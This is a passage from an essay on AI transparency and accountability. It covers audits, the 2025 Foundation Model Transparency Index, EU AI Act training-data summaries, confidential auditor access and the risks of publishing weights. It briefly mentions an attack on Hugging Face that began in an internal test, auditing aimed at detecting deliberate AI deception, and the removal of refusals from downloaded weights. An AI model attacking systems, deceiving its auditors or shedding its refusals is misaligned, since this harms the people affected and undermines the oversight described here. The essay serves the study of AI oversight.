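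| UK Information Commissioner | TikTok's use of children's data | A fine of £12.7 million |

Published training data mattered in the first two cases. In the other three, the people who acted relied on legal powers or a lawsuit and didn't need published weights.

Birhane and colleagues conclude that journalists' audits had the most impact. That ranking is shaky, because they compared hundreds of academic papers with work from a few of the best-known newsrooms, such as ProPublica and The Markup. An average newspaper investigation may achieve no more than an average conference paper. They argue more convincingly that auditors who name a company and ask for a particular change are harder to ignore than auditors who report that a type of system is biased.

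Who controls the audit also matters. The recruitment company HireVue hired the consultancy ORCAA to examine its tools and decided what the audit would cover. Critics accused HireVue of misrepresenting the findings. The company announced that it would stop analysing applicants' faces, but only after a campaign group filed a complaint with the US Federal Trade Commission.

Audits need a named target to hold anyone accountable, but most companies keep their training data private. Researchers therefore examine public datasets and try to draw conclusions about the whole industry. The organisation that published its dataset then has to answer for what the researchers find, while a company with the same images in a private collection does not. A developer who has seen this happen has a good reason to publish less.

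### What documentation adds

An auditor needs some information that the weights and data don't contain. Suppose the hospital with the three-weight readmission model had also tried a weight for the patient's postcode and dropped it because it lowered the priority of people from poor districts. The hospital would have to record this, because nobody could discover it from the three remaining weights. It would also have to record that it built the model to schedule follow-up calls and that a ward now uses it to decide who can go home.

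Documentation can also supply the standard for an audit. If a developer publishes a description of how its model should behave, as the Apertus team did with its charter, an auditor can show that a reply breaks a stated rule. Without such a description, the developer can respond that the model behaved as intended.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the 2025 edition of an annual survey by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on 100 items that illustrate how much documentation could cover. Thirty-four concern how the model was made, including how much the developer paid the people who produced training data, where they lived and what instructions they got. Another 30 concern the model and its release, including which outside organisations tested it beforehand. The last 36 concern what happens after release, such as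 how many people use the model, what they use it for, and how often the developer enforces its rules against misuse. Hardly any of those 36 could be assessed from the weights and training data.

Outsiders can check some of these statements. If a developer publishes the weights, test questions and code, anyone can repeat the test. But Wan and colleagues found that companies often gave too little detail for others to repeat their tests, and that none adequately reported how much their training data overlapped with their tests. That omission is serious, given the Olmo 3 team's experience with leaked test questions.

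Other statements are almost impossible to check from outside. In 2024 several companies told the Index team that they had used no human labour to create training data. Readers can't confirm this from the weights, and may not be able to confirm it from the data either. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) add in *Frontier AI Auditing* that readers can seldom tell from a published test report whether the developer softened or withheld bad results. Some developers mention outside testers without naming them. The Index measures whether a company has disclosed something, which is useful, but a high score doesn't mean the disclosures are true.

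### Companies that publish weights and little else

The 13 companies in the 2025 Index had a mean score of 40.69 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

The fall in transparency scores since 2024 overstates how much companies' behaviour changed. Stanford CRFM's team replaced many of the index's items and made others stricter. It also added four companies that scored poorly, and without them the 2025 mean would have been about 49. Companies also cooperated less. According to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30 per cent of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74 per cent the year before. But some of the decline is real. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

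The five developers of open-weight models did better on average than the eight developers of closed ones. Their individual scores give a different impression:

| Developer | Score in 2025 |
|---|---|
| IBM (open-weight) | 95 |
| AI21 Labs (open-weight) | 66 |
| Average of the eight closed developers | 35 |
| DeepSeek (open-weight) | 32 |
| Meta (open-weight) | 31 |
| Alibaba (open-weight) | 26 |

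IBM and AI21 Labs raise the open-weight average to 50. The other three open-weight developers, whose models are far more influential, all score below the average closed developer. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that Meta released Llama 4 without a technical report. Anyone could download the model and examine its activations, but they would have to guess much of how Meta made it.

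IBM was the only one of the 13 companies to describe its training data in enough detail for outsiders to reproduce it, and the only one to give outsiders such as auditors access to it. The Index covers companies with major commercial models, so it leaves out the Allen Institute and the Swiss group behind Apertus. Including them would have raised the open developers' average but not changed DeepSeek's or Meta's scores.

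### What the law treats as openness

According to recital 102 of the European Union's AI Act, regulators should consider a model with a free and open-source licence highly transparent if its developer has published its weights and information about its architecture and use. A recital explains the purpose of an EU law but isn't binding by itself. This one doesn't list training data among the things to publish, so a developer could meet the description and still leave an auditor with almost no idea what the model learned from.

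In return, Article 53 of the Act exempts these developers from preparing technical documentation for regulators and information for companies that build on the model. Under Recital 104, the exemption does not cover models that present a "systemic risk", the Act's term for the danger from the most capable models. Every developer must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content because, according to the same recital, an open release doesn't necessarily reveal much about the data.

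The exemption is odd because it excuses developers who publish weights from writing documentation, although the weights don't provide the information that documentation would. Its defenders could reasonably point out that it spares small groups of researchers a good deal of paperwork and doesn't extend to the models that worry regulators most, but neither point makes the weights a substitute for documentation.

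The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the minimum that summaries of training data should contain. Pinsent Masons explains that developers must, among other things, list the websites that supplied the most data. The duty took effect in August 2025, and enforcement began a year later.

Developers were slow to comply. In December 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) reported that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had released major models without any meaningful summary. The following March, Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) reviewed five early summaries, mostly from open-source developers, and found all but the one for Microsoft's Phi acceptable.

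The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group that Birhane founded at Trinity College Dublin, grades the summaries for transparency and for how useful they are to people who want to exercise their rights. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists 80 summaries, 64 of them graded, and another 46 models that appear to need one and don't have it. These are some of the grades:

| Developer and model | Transparency | Usefulness |
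|---|---|---|
| Pleias, Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative, Apertus 1.5 | B+ | A+ |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |
| Microsoft, Phi-4 | D | F |

The models without a summary include gpt-oss, whose training data Finke had to infer from its token table.

AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) explains the low grades. Most developers mention Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages released in dated versions, but don't say which version they used, so a newspaper can't check whether its articles were included. No developer named the websites it had crawled itself. Some wrote that they "may" filter out illegal material, which leaves open whether they did.

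These grades come from a research group that wants fuller disclosure, and they are not legal findings. A developer could fairly object that a summary need not list every source, and that a complete list would show competitors how to copy its data. But naming the version of Common Crawl would take one line and reveal little. A publisher could then search an index of that version and check in milliseconds whether it includes the publisher's work.

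The European rule relies on copyright holders learning enough from a summary to act on it. California's AB 2013, in effect since January 2026, does too. It requires developers of generative AI to post a general description of their training data, including where it came from and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. But a novelist who reads that a dataset includes copyrighted books still doesn't know whether it includes hers.

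Other laws concern audits, including New York City's requirement for annual audits of AI hiring tools and Illinois' SB 315. An audit requirement relies on a specialist, rather than the public, to interpret the information. It therefore depends on the specialist seeing enough to reach a sound conclusion and being able to report it to someone with the power to act.

### Confidential access for chosen auditors

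Brundage and colleagues argue that publication alone can't give people well-founded trust in the most capable AI systems. Many of the relevant details are confidential, some for good reasons, and interpreting them takes expertise. They propose that independent auditors examine a company's private information and publish their conclusions, as accountants do with financial records. The proposal covers only closed models and has four levels of assurance:

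| Level | What the auditor gets | Is it feasible? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Queries to several versions of a model, with filters on or off, and a few internal documents, usually for some weeks | Yes |
| 2 | Partial access to the model's internals, samples of logs and training data, records of decisions and staff interviews, for months | Expected in 2026, with investment |
| 3 | Full white-box access to all the company's models and detailed logs, for years | Not yet |
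| 4 | Continuous checks designed to detect deliberate deception | Not yet |

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model immediately gets the white-box access that a hired auditor would get only at the third level, but never gets the interviews and decision records that come with the second. An outsider may therefore be able to measure a tendency in an open model more thoroughly than a hired auditor can in a closed one, without knowing whether the developer knew about the tendency before release.

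A hired auditor can also examine models and practices that the company never makes public. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can be right about a company's best-known model and still miss a riskier one that only its staff use. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, began in an internal test, and an auditor would have had better warning of it from OpenAI's logs than from the weights.

Published files allow more independent investigation. A researcher who downloads a model needs nobody's permission, chooses what to investigate, and can report the results without showing them to the developer first. METR had less freedom when it investigated the Hugging Face attack, because it worked on OpenAI's terms. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) describes the danger of "audit-washing", in which powerful organisations use audits to look accountable without being so.

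Brundage and colleagues cite the collapses of Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when financial auditors earn most of their income from a few large clients. They want AI auditors to disclose their financial ties, work under standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and the industry. They also suggest finding ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. But companies can ignore outside researchers, dispute their methods or threaten them with legal action.

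In September 2026, Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Evaluators who are there every week might notice a trend in the logs before it led to an attack. But these promises are voluntary, and their value will depend on who chooses and pays the evaluators, what they can read, and whether they can publish findings the company dislikes.

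### How many people look

Publication lets many more people search for a fault, which may make up for their more limited information. Suppose a hired team with interviews and logs has a 60 per cent chance of finding a particular fault, and an outside researcher with the published files has a 5 per cent chance. If n outsiders work independently, the chance that at least one of them finds it is

1 − 0.95^n

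Ten outsiders have a 40 per cent chance between them of finding a flaw, 18 have the same chance as the hired team, and 50 have a 92 per cent chance. But if all 50 run the same standard test, they may do little better than one. A famous model may attract hundreds of researchers while an obscure one attracts none, so publishing the small model that a hospital or a lender uses doesn't guarantee that anyone will examine it, whereas a contract with an auditor does.

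### Misuse, privacy and copyright

Misuse is the best reason to keep some weights private. Anyone who has a model's weights can weaken its refusals, as Angell and colleagues did for their tests, and keep using the unsafe version. A company can close a customer's account or correct a filter on its own servers, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded.

The harm from disclosure depends on the model. Releasing the weights of a weak model such as OPEN-1B gives a criminal practically nothing new. If a model can break into well-defended computers, the benefit of more auditors would have to be very large to justify releasing its weights. Publishing documentation is much less risky than publishing weights, although a precise account of how a company's filters work could help people get round them.

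Publishing training data can harm the people in it. Anyone who downloaded CommonPool could find passport numbers and résumés in it. A hired auditor could have searched a private copy without spreading them further, but none did, and outsiders who had the data discovered the problem. Companies have built many private datasets from the same web pages, and nobody outside those companies can tell what the datasets contain.

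Copyright causes a similar difficulty. A developer that trained on novels may have no right to distribute them, so it may be unable to publish its training data even if it wants to. Courts disagree about whether weights can contain copies, so publishing weights carries some legal risk too. Poor records can also help a developer in court, as they helped Stability AI against Getty Images. Companies will have a reason to keep poor records as long as good ones mainly help the people suing them.

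For training data, a developer could combine publication with confidential access. It could keep the text private but let the public search an index that returns only the number of matches. A novelist could then search for an unusual sentence from her book to learn whether the data includes it. Someone would still have to check that the index covers all the data, including any parts that would embarrass the developer. An auditor with confidential access could do this by comparing the index with the records of the training run.
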